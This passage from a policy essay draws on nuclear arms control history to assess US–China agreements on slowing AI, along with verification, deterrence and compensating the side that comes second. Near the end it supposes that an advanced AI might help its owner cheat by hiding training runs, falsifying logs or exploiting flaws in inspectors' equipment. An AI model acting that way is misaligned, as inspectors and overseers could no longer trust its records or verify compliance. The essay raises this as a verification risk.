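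In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, uncertain period before human-level AI arrives, when rivals may misjudge each other. A slowdown would prolong that period, although public research would remove some of the uncertainty. The threat to destroy computing power is more worrying because leaders might attack on uncertain evidence, as with other deterrence by sabotage.

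The nuclear record suggests that the US and Chinese governments will start with promises that require little of them, as the nuclear powers did with detargeting. Unless a serious AI accident changes their minds, they will probably not let each other's inspectors into a data centre before the end of 2029. If they do so without such an accident, the nuclear comparison overstates their reluctance. After an accident, they are more likely to announce parallel steps within months than to negotiate inspections first, because that is how Bush and Gorbachev acted after the attempted coup of 1991. A treaty that began with inspections would show that this second prediction was wrong. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue to prepare ways of checking compliance now. That would be useful with or without an accident, since some of the tools will take years to build.

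### Making it safer to come second

The nuclear record most supports steps that make falling behind less harmful, because governments rarely made weapons they valued slower to launch unless they could still retaliate with others. Those other weapons may also protect a state that comes second in the AI race, if James Fearon is right that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another despite AI.

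The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues the opposite, that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they consider defeat worse and because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. This conclusion depends on defeat costing a state its sovereignty, which a secure deterrent would make less likely.

The United States might therefore gain if China is confident in its own deterrent, as Schelling thought a country could gain by helping to protect its rival from surprise attack. American planners who want to be able to destroy Chinese missiles would object. But if AI made those missiles easier to find, China would have more reason to keep racing.

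If security matters this much, no nuclear power will keep to a verified AI slowdown for more than a year while its official documents describe a rival's AI as a threat to its ability to retaliate. One counterexample would refute this prediction.

Companies have no equivalent of missile submarines, so making second place safer for them mostly means reducing their financial losses. A cap that let them sell more of their existing services would offset some of the loss, and shared research would help them catch up later. Neither would fully compensate a company that expected to win.

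### Where nuclear history gives no guidance

Unlike a missile, an advanced AI might help its owner cheat on an agreement. It could design a hidden training run, falsify logs or find flaws in the inspectors' equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI. The same systems might also help inspectors, and no nuclear case shows which side would benefit more.

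Slowing AI also has a downside that taking missiles off alert never had. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, faster progress would save people who would die during a long delay. Nuclear history cannot show how to weigh those deaths against a lower chance of catastrophe.

The nuclear record also doesn't show when to stop waiting. A missile can stay off alert indefinitely, but most advocates of pacing want to build more powerful AI eventually. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland wants many more. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in making AI behave as intended and experts agreed that the methods worked. That record would come from weaker models, so somebody would still have to judge whether the methods would work on stronger ones.
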